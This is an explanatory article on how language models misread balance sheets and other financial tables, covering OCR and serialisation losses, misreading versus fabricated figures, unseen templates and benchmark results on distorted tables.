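# How language models misread balance sheets and other financial tables in unfamiliar layouts

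## What a balance sheet asks of a language model

A balance sheet is a financial statement that lists what a company owns and what it owes on one date. Lenders, investors and auditors compare the balance sheets of thousands of companies, which requires copying the figures from annual reports into a database. Large language models increasingly do this copying. These programs learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, so when given a document and a question about it, they continue with an answer.

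Strong models copy most figures correctly, but their errors are hard to spot. A wrong figure is often another number from the right page, such as the previous year's inventory or the amount one line down. It has the right format and a believable size, and nothing in the answer marks it as wrong. These errors happen largely because a figure's meaning depends about as much on its position on the page as on its digits.

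### How the layout carries meaning

A balance sheet has three parts. Assets are things of value the company owns, liabilities are what it owes, and shareholders' equity is what the owners would have left if the company sold all its assets and paid off all its liabilities. The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), a brochure from the US markets regulator, states that assets equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity. This is an accounting identity, a relation that must hold in correct accounts. Each labelled row, such as inventory or long-term debt, is a line item.

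The balance sheet below is invented and simpler than a real one. After it comes an extract from one of its notes, which in a real report might appear forty pages later.

```
EXAMPLE COMPANY (invented)
Balance sheet at 31 December
(in thousands of dollars)

                           Note     2025     2024
Assets
  Current assets
    Cash                             120       95
    Receivables                      340      310
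    Inventory                        240      255
  Total current assets               700      660
  Property                           500      520
Total assets                       1,200    1,180

Liabilities and equity
  Payables                           270      295
  Long-term debt                     420      400
  Total liabilities                  690      695
  Equity                    12       510      485


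Note 12. Equity                     2025     2024
  Share capital                      560      560
  Accumulated losses                 (50)     (75)
```

The identity holds in both years: 690 plus 510 is 1,200, and 695 plus 485 is 1,180.

An accountant takes in the layout without noticing it. Only the heading above the cash line and the line's indentation mark cash as a current asset, meaning one that the company expects to turn into cash within a year. The heading and indentation also show that 700 is the sum of the three lines above it and that property is not part of that sum. A program that ignored the difference between items and subtotals and added up every 2025 figure in the asset block would get 3,100, counting the inventory three times.

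The columns of a balance sheet show which period each figure belongs to. *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*, the newest presentation standard from the International Accounting Standards Board, requires a company to show the preceding period next to the current one. If restating its earlier accounts materially changes the balance sheet at the start of the preceding period, the company must include that balance sheet too. So almost every line item has at least one other real figure, for the same item at a different date.

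When a balance sheet is labeled "in thousands of dollars", every amount on it must be multiplied by a thousand, but the label appears only once. Regulation S-X, the US rulebook on the form of financial statements, lets companies put it under the title, at the top of the money columns, or at a suitable point in the narrative text. For negative amounts, the rulebook requires only that they be clearly distinguishable as negative. Companies usually use brackets. The rule also mentions "red figures" and warns companies to consider what survives microfilming, a problem that black-and-white scans still pose today.

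The 12 beside equity refers to note 12, which breaks down the 510. The IASB requires such a cross-reference wherever a note has related information, so many real balance sheets have a column of small integers between the labels and the amounts.

Companies also have wide freedom over the arrangement. IFRS 18 does not prescribe the order or format of items, except that a company must separate current from non-current items or, where that gives a more useful summary, list everything in order of liquidity. The company may call the page a "balance sheet" or a "statement of financial position" and may choose its own labels, as long as they describe the items faithfully. IFRS 18 replaces IAS 1 only for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027, as BDO's *New rules for aggregation, disaggregation and labelling under IFRS 18* explains, so most reports now in circulation follow IAS 1. Regulation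 S-X does list line items for commercial and industrial companies, but banks, insurers and investment funds follow separate articles, and any company may combine small amounts with other lines. Anyone who collects balance sheets from many companies will therefore keep meeting unfamiliar layouts.

### From page to text

A language model can receive such a page either converted to text or as a picture. The picture requires a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as words.

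On the text route, optical character recognition (OCR) first converts a scanned page into text. *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a detection program finds the blocks on the page, such as headings, paragraphs and tables. Other steps crop and straighten each block, and recognition programs then convert its contents into characters. Developers have recently begun using language models for recognition, and sometimes for detection as well. A spreadsheet or a web page needs no OCR because it already consists of characters.

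Either way, the table must then become a single string, because a language model processes its input as a sequence. This step is serialisation. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, names Markdown, which separates cells with vertical bars, as the most common format, and lists JSON, HTML and LaTeX among the alternatives. A cruder extraction just writes out the words from left to right and top to bottom. Applied to the invented sheet, it gives this:

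```
EXAMPLE COMPANY (invented) Balance sheet at 31 December (in
thousands of dollars) Note 2025 2024 Assets Current assets Cash
120 95 Receivables 340 310 Inventory 240 255 Total current assets
700 660 Property 500 520 Total assets 1,200 1,180 Liabilities and
equity Payables 270 295 Long-term debt 420 400 Total liabilities
690 695 Equity 12 510 485
```

The extracted text keeps every figure but loses the alignment. The first number after "Cash" is the 2025 amount, but the first number after "Equity" is a note reference, and the 2025 amount comes second. Markdown would preserve this difference by keeping an empty cell in the cash row, but only if the extraction step had recognised the blank as a cell. The indentation is also lost, so only the word "Total" shows that 700 includes the three amounts before it. The years appear once, near the start, and the model has to match 255 to 2024 by counting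 positions. On a real sheet with fifty lines, many of the amounts are far from that heading.

Two further losses depend on the document's layout and length. Some companies print assets on the left of the page and liabilities on the right, and extracting the text from left to right produces lines such as "Cash 120 95 Payables 270 295". Many systems also cut a long report into pieces and give the model only those that seem relevant to the question. If the cut falls just below the title, the words "in thousands" never reach the model.

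In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order in which a table is written out affects lookups. They generated tables of 256 random values, in shapes from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. They wrote out each table twice, once row by row under a single header line and once column by column with each header next to its own values. The model was given a value in one column and had to return the value from another column in the same row. The cells, question and answer were the same for both versions of a table.

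On the tallest tables, models scored 42.3 to 54.0 percentage points higher with row-by-row text than with column-by-column text, depending on the model. On the widest, they scored 35.0 to 59.0 points higher with column-by-column text. When Qwen2.5-Coder-3B received the widest tables row by row, 69.0% of its answers came from the correct row and only 4.0% from the correct column. It usually found the right record but miscounted the position within it. The pattern reversed when the tallest tables were written column by column, with 77.0% of answers coming from the correct column and 7.0% from the correct row.

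A balance sheet is tall and narrow, so the usual row-by-row text suits it. A ten-year summary is wider, and a fund's spreadsheet with a column for every month is wider still. If the pattern holds for these wider tables, the typical error will be to pick the right line item at the wrong date. The rates should not be applied to real accounts, because the models (two Qwen2.5 models with three billion parameters each, and Phi-3.5 Mini) date from 2024 and are far smaller than those a bank would use in late 2026. Random strings also give a model none of the help that a word like "inventory" does.

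### From page to picture

A vision-language model takes the page as an image instead of a string of text. A component called a vision encoder converts regions of the image into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the question. The entries in each column stay vertically aligned in the image, and brackets and indentation are at least present in what the model receives.

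In *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, Lo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models handle grids of numbers better as images than as text. They trained GLM-4-9B, a text model, and Glyph, a related model with a vision encoder, to transpose the grids (turn rows into columns). With text input, the share of perfect answers fell from 92.7% on 12 by 12 grids to 0.8% on 20 by 20 grids. With images, it was still 90.8% at the larger size. An image of the serialised string, which loses the grid layout, led to worse results than plain text, so the advantage seems to come from preserving the layout, not from the use of an image. The task is much less forgiving than reading a balance sheet, because one misplaced number among 400 makes the whole answer wrong, and a balance sheet has words to help the model find the right figure.

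Evidence from real documents is mixed on whether models do better with extracted text or with the page image. In *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026), a system that combined PaddleOCR with the vision-language model MiniCPM-o-2.6 got 87.27% of fields right, against 55.38% when the same model received the PDF directly. But the system also selected the relevant pages before querying the model. Without that step it scored 63.25%, so a good part of the advantage came from page selection. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on business documents and concluded that powerful ones do about as well from the image alone as with OCR text added. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) reports a large deficit for text-only input even with better OCR, although its test sets require visual information from the page.

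That last work also shows how a good OCR score can mislead. It grades OCR programs by the share of a page's words they recover, regardless of where those words appear in the transcript. On a set of forms called DeepForm, PaddleOCR recovered 95.6% of the words and the older program Tesseract 66.8%. By this measure, a transcript of the invented sheet with the inventory and receivables figures swapped would score 100%.

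The two routes tend to go wrong in different ways. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *FINCRITICALED*, compared 13 systems on pages from financial documents and found that specialised OCR systems make systematic recognition errors, while general models that take images tend to add text that is not on the page or change details to fit the context. These changed details can be harder to spot than garbled characters because they look plausible.

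### Misreading and fabrication

Two kinds of wrong figure need separate names, because different checks catch them. A misreading is a real figure from the document with the wrong row, period, scale or sign. A fabrication is a figure that appears nowhere in the document and does not follow from it. On the invented sheet they look like this:

| Error | Figure requested | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
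|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading: wrong row | Inventory, 2025 | $240,000 | $340,000 (receivables) |
| Misreading: wrong period | Inventory, 2025 | $240,000 | $255,000 (inventory, 2024) |
| Misreading: wrong scale | Inventory, 2025 | $240,000 | $240 |
| Misreading: wrong sign | Accumulated profit or loss, 2025 | –$50,000 | $50,000 |
| Fabrication | Inventory, 2025 | $240,000 | $287,000 |

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) identifies scale errors as a recurring failure, such as when a model reports "$150" where the document has "$150 million". He and colleagues give an example of a sign error, in which "(1,200)" is transcribed as "1,200". Dropping the parentheses turns a loss into a profit.

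A figure can be legitimate without appearing on the balance sheet if it can be calculated from figures that do. For example, working capital is current assets minus current liabilities. If payables are the company's only current liability, its working capital for 2025 is 700 minus 270, or 430.

A model can also go wrong when asked about a line that the balance sheet does not have. Suppose someone asks for the company's goodwill, the premium that it paid when it bought other businesses, and the sheet has no line for it. Under Regulation S-X, a company should leave out the caption for an item that it does not have, but it may also merge an immaterial amount into another line, so a missing line does not prove that the amount is zero. The right answer is that the sheet does not show goodwill. A model that answers $85,000 has made up a figure, and one that answers zero has assumed something that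 the sheet does not establish.

OCR slightly blurs the boundary between copying a figure and fabricating one. If it turns 240 into 248 and the language model then reports 248, the model has copied its input correctly, but the system as a whole has produced a figure that appears nowhere on the page. Whether testers attribute the error to OCR or to the language model therefore depends on whether they compare the model's answer with the OCR text or only with the page.

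### Faithful to the document, or true

Researchers use "hallucination" for many sorts of false output, which causes confusion here because a balance sheet can itself be wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factuality by what the output is compared with. An output is factual if it agrees with the world, as established by an outside authority. It is an intrinsic hallucination if it conflicts with the model's input, and an extrinsic one if the input doesn't settle the question and the output conflicts with the model's training data.

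In their example, a document claims that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. When asked where the games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but still an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Suppose the invented company's equity at the end of 2025 was $530,000, but a clerk mistakenly entered 510 on the sheet. A model that reports $510,000 is faithful to the document but repeats its error. If the model instead reports $530,000, perhaps because it saw the corrected accounts during training, the figure is correct but counts as a hallucination because the document doesn't support it. For extraction, the model must report $510,000, because the user asked what the sheet shows and an auditor looking for the clerk's error needs to see the figure as entered.

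Every misreading in the table above is an intrinsic hallucination in this sense, since each answer contradicts the sheet. So is the fabricated inventory figure. The goodwill figure is harder to classify because the meaning of "intrinsic" has changed. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Ji and colleagues called an output intrinsic if it contradicted the source and extrinsic if the source could not confirm it. The invented goodwill would be extrinsic under that definition, but HalluLens counts output that the input does not support as intrinsic. The newer usage fits extraction better because a model that offers $85,000 as a figure from this sheet has misstated what the sheet contains.

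### Why the answer comes out complete

Before language models, firms extracted figures with parsers, programs that follow fixed rules about where each value appears. A simple rule might be to find the line that begins with "Inventory" and take the first number on it. When a British company labels the line "Stocks", the rule finds nothing and leaves the field empty, which prompts someone to investigate. Parsers can also return a wrong value without warning. The same rule applied to the equity line of the invented sheet returns 12, the note number. But people tend to notice $12,000 of equity in a company with $1.2 million of assets, and the rule will make the same error on every sheet with that layout, so one correction fixes them all.

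A language model can easily interpret "Stocks" without a rule because the word appears in thousands of the accounts it was trained on. This flexibility is the main reason for using one. However, the model has no built-in step that requires it to locate the cell before answering. It generates its reply one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. After a question about 2025 inventory, the likely continuation is an amount of money, even when the link between label, column and figure is weak. The same flexibility that helps with unfamiliar labels therefore allows the model to answer when a parser would have stopped at a gap.

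In the lookup experiment by Ma and colleagues, between 95.3% and 100% of replies contained a value that occurs in the table. This range includes the widest tables in row-by-row text, where Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the correct cell 2.7% of the time, so nearly all of its wrong answers there still contained a value from the table. The prompt told the models to return only the value, which left them little room to express doubt. An instruction that allows "not found" lets a model abstain, and Bang and colleagues count abstention among the methods that reduce hallucination, but it works only if the model can tell when it has failed to find the right cell.

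Better document preparation alone does not remove the problem. *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) tested open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, in a system with both OCR and a step that rebuilds table structure. The share of table questions answered correctly was mostly 23% or lower, and confident wrong answers remained frequent. Those models now have stronger successors, but the person checking the output faces the same difficulty with any model. Inventory of $255,000 looks no more suspicious than $240,000, and a whole column copied from the wrong year will still add up.

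## Documents in a template the system has not seen

A template is a fixed arrangement of labels and values that many documents share. Extraction models trained on labelled examples of one document type often do much worse on a new template. General language models seem to do only slightly worse, but the evidence comes mostly from invoices and forms, and some of it is weaker than it looks.

### How to tell that a layout is unfamiliar

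A layout is unfamiliar to a model if the model's training data contained little or nothing like it. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check this, and researchers rely on proxies instead.

The most direct way to test a model on an unfamiliar template is to train it on documents in some templates and test it on documents in another. Researchers can do this only with models they train themselves. With a commercial model, they can keep a template out of the examples in the prompt, but the model's training data may still have included it.

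Researchers can also alter the layout on purpose. *Do-GOOD* (2023), a set of tests for document models, changes the text, image and layout of a page separately, for example by putting a photograph behind the text of a form. Such tests show which of the three a model depends on. But altering a page, or shifting or merging the cells of a table, can make it harder to read as well as less familiar.

Researchers can also test a model on a document type or language that is rare in its training data. *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding* (El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) tested a small document model on Chinese pages, which made up about 1% of its training data. A low score on those pages may be due to difficulty reading the characters as much as to the layout.

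El Hachem and colleagues had the training data, so they could also measure novelty. They compared it with NoveltySet, a collection of more than 10,000 pages whose structures were absent from training. A vision encoder converted each page into 576 numbers, and a simple classifier used those numbers to predict whether the page came from NoveltySet or the training data. It separated the two almost perfectly. The encoder therefore represents the two sets differently, though the difference could be due to scan quality rather than page structure.

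Standard benchmarks often test models on templates that also appear in the training data. Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks*, examined SROIE, a popular set of scanned receipts, and found that 75% of the test receipts shared a template with a training receipt. When they regrouped the receipts so that no business appeared in both sets, the average F1 of 14 models fell from 94.34 to 85.60. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines precision, the share of returned values that are right, with recall, the share of available values that the system found. Layout probably explains only part of the fall, because two of the four fields are the business's name and address, which a model could have memorised from the original training set.

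Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found a similar overlap in a benchmark for sorting pages by type, where 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. On documents from other sources, models that used only the page image lost up to 28 percentage points, while models that used the text lost 3 to 4. Sorting pages differs from extracting figures, but the result suggests that what a model learns about wording transfers better than what it learns about appearance.

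### Models trained for extraction

*VRDU* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that includes a test on unseen templates. One of its two collections consists of forms that foreign agents file with the US government, in three templates. In the unseen-template task, a model is trained on two of the templates and tested on the third.

After training on 200 forms, the four models scored between 87.9 and 90.5 on test forms that used the same templates. Their scores fell by 13 to 27 points on a new template. LayoutLMv3, which reads text, position and image together, had the second-best score on familiar templates, at 89.8, and the worst on new ones, at 62.6. For these models, scores on familiar templates were a poor guide to performance on new ones.

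The other collection consists of invoices and receipts for political advertising on US television. Models scored less than one point lower when the template was new to them. The collection has many templates with few examples of each, so the models had already trained on varied layouts, which probably explains the small drop. If so, training on fifty layouts with four examples each may prepare a model better than training on two layouts with a hundred examples each.

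A new template also uses new words. In one advertising invoice, the television station's name appeared beside the label "Station", and the model FormNet returned nothing for that field. A fixed rule that looks for "Inventory" similarly fails on "Stocks".

In *What is the value of {templates}?*, Zmigrod, Shetty and colleagues (2024) use "template" to mean the phrasing of a question. Their template-change tests vary that phrasing, so they provide no evidence about unseen layouts, but they do show that models of that period also depended on familiar phrasing. The researchers trained DocLLM, a document model with 1.5 billion parameters, on questions about the advertising invoices. When every training question had the form "What is the value for the…?", the model scored 46.3 out of 100 on more varied questions. After training on a similar number of varied questions, it scored 92.6.

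### The electricity invoices

General language models need no training on a particular document type, so they might avoid this dependence. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez and Sánchez (2026) tested this on computer-generated Spanish invoices that imitate those of real electricity companies. They compared Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small with an older classifier that Sánchez and a colleague had trained on the same dataset.

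The classifier processed eleven words at a time and used the neighbours of the middle word to predict which field, if any, that word belonged to. Its precision was 91.86% on templates from its training data but fell to 67.20% on a template it had not seen, presumably because many of the neighbouring words had changed.

The language models received each invoice as Markdown text, along with a description of every field and three example invoices. The examples came from templates that arrange information in tables, while the test invoices came from templates that spread it over columns. Gemini reached a precision of 95.24% and Mistral 91.50%.

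Those two figures are not directly comparable with the classifier's 67.20%. The classifier's unseen template was T7, while the language models' were T3, T5 and T6, and nobody tested both systems on the same one. T7 may be harder. T3, T5 and T6 also have the fewest fields to extract, 51 to 53 each, against 62 to 75 for the other three templates in the study. Gómez and Sánchez also did not grade the language models on fields that the conversion to Markdown had lost.

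"Unseen" is also a weaker claim for the language models, because their training data may have included the invoices in this public dataset or the real invoices that the dataset imitates. The test shows only that the layouts differed from those in the prompt.

A comparison within the study gives better evidence that it matters little whether the examples resemble the test invoices. In another run, the examples came from T1, T2 and T3 and the test invoices from T4, T5 and T6, with no attempt to keep similar layouts apart. Gemini's F1 was 97.61 in that run, compared with 96.95 when the examples and test invoices looked different.

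But without examples, Gemini's F1 was only 78.39 and Mistral's was 82.92. If similar and dissimilar examples help about equally, they probably teach the model something other than layout, such as which of several date formats to return. The dataset treats "12 de enero de 2021" and "12/01/2021" as separate fields.

Some layouts also caused more errors than others whether or not they were new. Without examples, Gemini's precision was 86.91% on T1, which has clear tables, and 77.67% on T5, which packs text into several columns. Gómez and Sánchez attribute the difference to the conversion to Markdown, which preserves T1's tables but scrambles T5's columns. When a system misreads a balance sheet in an unfamiliar layout, the cause may therefore be the text extraction rather than the layout's novelty.

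Mistral found nearly every available value but returned more wrong ones than Gemini. Gómez and Sánchez think Mistral tends to fill in fields that the invoice does not contain. On a balance sheet, that tendency would produce the invented goodwill figure described earlier. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may leave missing fields blank more reliably.

### The same forms, seen and unseen

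In *Problem Solved?*, Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025) came closer to a like-for-like test by giving the registration forms from VRDU to both general language models and two models they had trained on such forms.

| Model | F1, seen template | F1, unseen template |
|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3, trained on forms | 60.3 | 19.4 |
| ERNIE-Layout, trained on forms | 66.3 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o, text | 79.8 | 78.8 |
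| GPT-4o, page image | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-vision, page image | 89.0 | 89.1 |

The general models' steady scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because these models were given no example forms. The researchers had not shown them either template, so there was little reason for the scores to differ. Runs with examples in the prompt are more informative. In those runs, GPT-4o's scores in the two conditions stayed within about one point of each other.

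The gap between the two groups of models is also hard to interpret. LayoutLMv3 scored only 60.3 even on a familiar template, whereas Wang and colleagues got about 90 from it on the same kind of forms, so its training may have gone badly here. The scoring was also lenient, accepting any answer more than 80% similar to the correct one. That makes sense for people's names, but it would also accept 1,250,000 when the correct amount is 1,240,000.

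More recent models still benefit from knowledge of particular layouts. In *EvoKIE*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Sol on FATURA, a collection of invoices in 50 layouts with 31 fields to extract. Without examples, it got 97.73% of fields right but only 65% of invoices entirely right. On DocILE, a more varied set of business documents, Kimi-K3.1-Pro got 2.21% of documents entirely right, the highest score for a general model without examples. Its field accuracy was 87.73%, but that measure counts a field as correct if it is absent from the document and left blank. Its F1 was 47.96.

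Liu and colleagues then had an AI agent sort labelled documents into groups and write an extraction program for each group. A router sends each new document to one of these programs. If the program rejects the document as outside its scope, a language model extracts the fields instead, guided by an example from the group. This system got 92.67% of the FATURA invoices and 25.14% of the DocILE documents entirely right.

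On DocILE, a method that puts similar labelled documents into the prompt raised the share of documents that Qwen3.8-Max got entirely right from 0.83% to 17.96%, without layout-specific programs. Part of this gain comes from learning what the annotators wanted. The experiment did not hold out any layouts, so it shows how much it helps to know a layout and its labels, but not how the system would handle a new layout.

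### Giving the model a map of the page

If a model fails because it cannot make out the structure of a new page, a separate program can supply a layout prior, a list of the page's blocks that the model receives before it starts reading. El Hachem and colleagues divide reading a page into two steps. The model first finds a block and recognises its type, then copies its contents. An error in the first step can ruin the second, causing the model to skip the block or repeat a line endlessly.

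In their system, a detector draws a box around each block and labels it as a heading, paragraph, table or something else. Another step writes the boxes out as text, with coordinates on a grid from 0 to 500. For the invented balance sheet, the result might look like this in simplified form:

```
INVENTED LAYOUT PRIOR
block            left    top   right   bottom
section header     60     40     240       55
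text               60     60     240       72
table              60     90     440      420
```

The model receives this list together with the image of the whole page, so it can still find a block that the detector missed. Some earlier systems cut out each box and passed on only those pieces, so any missed block was lost.

El Hachem and colleagues tested the method on a model with 258 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. On the Chinese pages, the score for reproducing table structure rose from about 1% to 43%, and the score that also counted cell contents rose from 1% to 36%. These are large improvements, but both scores are still far too low for copying accounts.

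On NoveltySet, F1 rose from 37 to 92. The original model had a precision of 94% but found only 26% of the content, so its main failure was leaving things out. Missing rows in a balance sheet are easier to notice than a wrong figure if someone looks at the transcript, but they may go unnoticed if another model answers questions from it.

The gains may not all come from the prior. The improved model also had further training, and the experiment did not test a model with the same training but without the prior. Results on English text also improved greatly, although language was not the obstacle there. The detector has its own training data too, and it could produce a misleading map for a layout it has not seen.

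### From invoices to balance sheets

Most fields on an invoice have one correct value, while a balance sheet has figures for several periods and nested subtotals. A layout prior like the one above locates the table but does not identify the 2024 column or show that "Total current assets" is the sum of three rows. It should therefore help more when a model misses a table than when it takes a figure from the wrong year.

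The closest test of repeated and grouped values uses advertising invoices, which list many advertising slots, each with a description, dates and a price. FormNet scored 60 to 70 points lower on these groups than on single fields, even with familiar templates. Some of that gap comes from Wang and colleagues' crude rule for assembling the groups, which started a new slot whenever a field type repeated. Still, the size of the gap suggests that grouped values can be harder to extract than values in an unfamiliar template, at least for older models.

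Keeping the columns aligned in the text helps models extract the right values. In *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting fields from documents, models that scored above 90% gained 3 to 8 percentage points when the text preserved the page's spacing instead of only its reading order, and smaller models gained up to 18. This is probably worth trying on a balance sheet with several periods before any retraining.

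A good average score on ordinary pages is weak evidence that a model will read unusual ones well. *CC-OCR V2* (2026), which analyzes the failures of models that read document images, found small differences between models on clear pages with simple layouts and larger ones on forms, lists and pages that mix languages within a line. A bank that handles foreign accounts or private-fund spreadsheets should therefore test a system on companies whose documents were not used to set it up, and score wrong-year and wrong-subtotal errors separately. None of the unseen-template tests above scored these errors separately, so they don't show how often a new balance sheet layout leads a current model to return a real figure from the wrong place.

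## Tables with shifted, merged or reordered cells

Many tables are already damaged when they reach a language model, because OCR or a file converter has shifted a column down by a row, merged two rows or put a value under the wrong header. *On the Comprehensibility of Multi-structured Financial Documents using LLMs and Pre-processing Tools* (2025) traces many wrong answers about financial documents to structure that the tables lost during conversion. In *ParseBench-2*, a benchmark for such converters, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify swapped column headers as a critical error, meaning one that can mislead a reader.

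A person can often see how a table is damaged and still read the right figure. In the Microsoft study *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do the same. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, scored about 9 percentage points lower on damaged tables, and GPT-5.4 scored 19 points lower. The models had the most trouble with columns that had shifted up or down.

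### Nine kinds of damage

The researchers took questions about Wikipedia tables from the public collection WikiTableQuestions. A program damaged the tables in places relevant to the answers, producing 3,891 altered versions. Claude Opus 4.5 then discarded versions whose meaning had changed and those where the damage did not affect how to find the answer. Five human reviewers checked the remaining 640 and accepted 506, based on 316 original tables. The damage does not change the correct answer to any question.

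The study calls a distortion semantic if it affects what a value or label means, and structural if it affects where values and labels appear in the table. The examples below apply each kind to the invented balance sheet.

| Distortion | Kind | What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character swap | Semantic | A character turns into a similar-looking one | 240 becomes 24O, with a letter O |
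| Stray character | Semantic | A mark gets into a value | 340 becomes 3'40 |
| Separator swap | Semantic | Commas and decimal points trade places | 1,200 becomes 1.200 |
| Label mismatch | Semantic | A label contradicts its values | The heading reads "in thousands of litres" |
| Vertical shift | Structural | Some columns move up or down | The 2025 column slips down one row |
| Horizontal shift | Structural | A row's values move left or right | Inventory for 2024, 255, lands under 2025 |
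| Content merge | Structural | Separate cells or rows become one | One row reads "Cash Receivables", "120 340" |
| Content split | Structural | One row spreads over two | Long-term debt has 420 on one row and 400 on the next |
| Footnote injection | Structural | A note marker gets into a cell | 420 becomes 420 (1) |

A vertical shift of the 2025 column does this to the asset rows:

```
INVENTED EXAMPLE: 2025 column shifted down one row

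                          2025     2024
Cash                                 95
Receivables                120      310
Inventory                  340      255
Total current assets       240      660
Property                   700      520
Total assets               500    1,180
                         1,200
```

A careful reader can tell that the column has shifted down because the cell beside cash is empty and there is a figure below the last row. The totals confirm the shift, since current assets of 240 cannot include inventory of 340. A model that only reads across the inventory row returns 340, which is the receivables figure.

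### Accuracy on intact and damaged tables

Dutta and colleagues ran the models on 24 May 2026. In the set-up shown here, each model received the table as Markdown text and could use Python to work on it. The last column gives the score when the instructions also warned that the table might contain errors.

| Model | Intact | Damaged | Damaged, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.55% | 78.85% | 84.46% |
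| GPT-5.4 | 83.99% | 65.02% | 74.11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.66% | 21.98% | 22.66% |
| TableGPT2-7B | 46.96% | 10.84% | 14.69% |

According to the study's abstract, frontier models reach only 68% on damaged tables, but Opus 4.6 reached 78.85% here. The 68% matches the average across all ten set-ups in which the researchers ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, including some without code and some with an image instead of text. The 78.85% better indicates what a well-equipped system could do at the time.

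TableGPT2-7B had special training on tables, but this did not prevent it from losing more than three quarters of its accuracy. The comparison does not show that table training makes a model fragile, because TableGPT2-7B is also much smaller than the two leading models.

Code helped Opus 4.6 only on damaged tables. Without code, it scored 72.46% on damaged tables and 87.98% on intact ones, and the intact score was about the same with code. Page images gave no consistent advantage over text. On tables with structural damage, with code available, Opus 4.6 did worse with images than with text (68.30% against 73.96%), while GPT-5.4 did slightly better with images. An image preserves a table's layout, but this is less useful when the layout is wrong.

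The averages hide large differences between kinds of damage. These are the scores with text and code, without and then with the warning:

| Distortion | Questions | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character swap | 101 | 79% → 91% | 64% → 79% |
| Stray character | 38 | 95% → 95% | 89% → 95% |
| Separator swap | 70 | 90% → 91% | 74% → 86% |
| Label mismatch | 32 | 75% → 81% | 53% → 69% |
| Vertical shift | 61 | 52% → 57% | 36% → 36% |
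| Horizontal shift | 56 | 100% → 100% | 73% → 91% |
| Content merge | 95 | 67% → 75% | 57% → 65% |
| Content split | 31 | 87% → 94% | 94% → 90% |
| Footnote injection | 22 | 77% → 82% | 68% → 64% |

Opus 4.6 answered every question about a horizontally shifted table but only about half of those about a vertically shifted one. This is probably because each column in a Wikipedia table usually has a different kind of value. If a row shifts sideways, a country's name may land under "Year", and the mistake is obvious from that row alone. After a vertical shift, each column still contains the right kind of value, so a model has to compare columns over many rows to find the problem.

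A balance sheet may reverse this pattern. Its money columns all look alike, so if 255 slides from 2024 to 2025, it still looks plausible. A vertical shift breaks the sums, but a Wikipedia table often has no sums to check. The perfect score on horizontal shifts may therefore not carry over to extracting accounts.

The researchers also damaged each table in only one way, while a bad scan can shift a column and garble its digits at the same time. Because they kept only damage that affected the answer, the scores do not measure how often ordinary conversion errors lead to wrong figures. They did not report how people scored on the same questions, so some of the tables may be hard for people too.

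Language models can misread financial spreadsheets even when the tables are undamaged. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 fund spreadsheets generated from the layouts of eight real ones, with features such as multi-line headers and rows that separate one fund from the next. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.4% of the questions correctly. Many of the questions required calculation, so layout accounts for only part of the errors.

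### Assuming that the table is sound

Dutta and colleagues conclude that language models tend to treat tables as well formed. Sometimes a model fails to detect damage in a table and reads the values in the positions where they appear. At other times it discards a damaged entry as noise, although the correct value is recoverable.

Code can hide the second error. Suppose someone asks for the sum of cash, receivables and inventory after the inventory figure has changed from 240 to 24O, with a letter O in place of the zero. A script that converts the column to numbers and skips any value it can't convert will return 460 instead of 700, without an error message.

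The warning's effect supports this diagnosis for some kinds of damage. The warning, a single added instruction, raised GPT-5.4's score on swapped characters from 64% to 79%, so the model could already repair many of them but didn't by default. But it made no difference to GPT-5.4's score on vertical shifts with text and code. Those errors must have a cause other than a careless assumption, perhaps difficulty in tracking positions across a whole table. The weaker models hardly benefited from the warning.

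### What a warning can and cannot fix

The added instruction tells the model to correct structural or semantic inconsistencies before it analyses the table. Its examples are shifted rows and shifted columns, which both appear in the test, so the model gets a strong hint about what to look for.

Opus 4.6 scored only 57.38% on vertical shifts with text and code. Dutta and colleagues present this as the result of their best configuration. That configuration had the best overall score, but on vertical shifts Opus 4.6 scored 63.93% with an image and code, and 70.49% when it received only the file and had to open it with code. The gap between 57.38% and 70.49% is eight answers out of 61, so it is weak evidence that leaving the table out of the prompt helps.

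The study did not measure how the warning affects answers about intact tables, where it could lead a model to "correct" figures that were already right. The researchers suspect this kind of over-correction in some of GPT-5.4's set-ups, where the warning slightly lowered the score on vertical shifts.

If the converter moved a column in a set of accounts, the model should move it back, but it should leave unchanged any wrong figure that the company itself printed. The converted text alone may not show which kind of error it is. It would be safer to instruct the model to flag the inconsistency and check the original page before changing anything.

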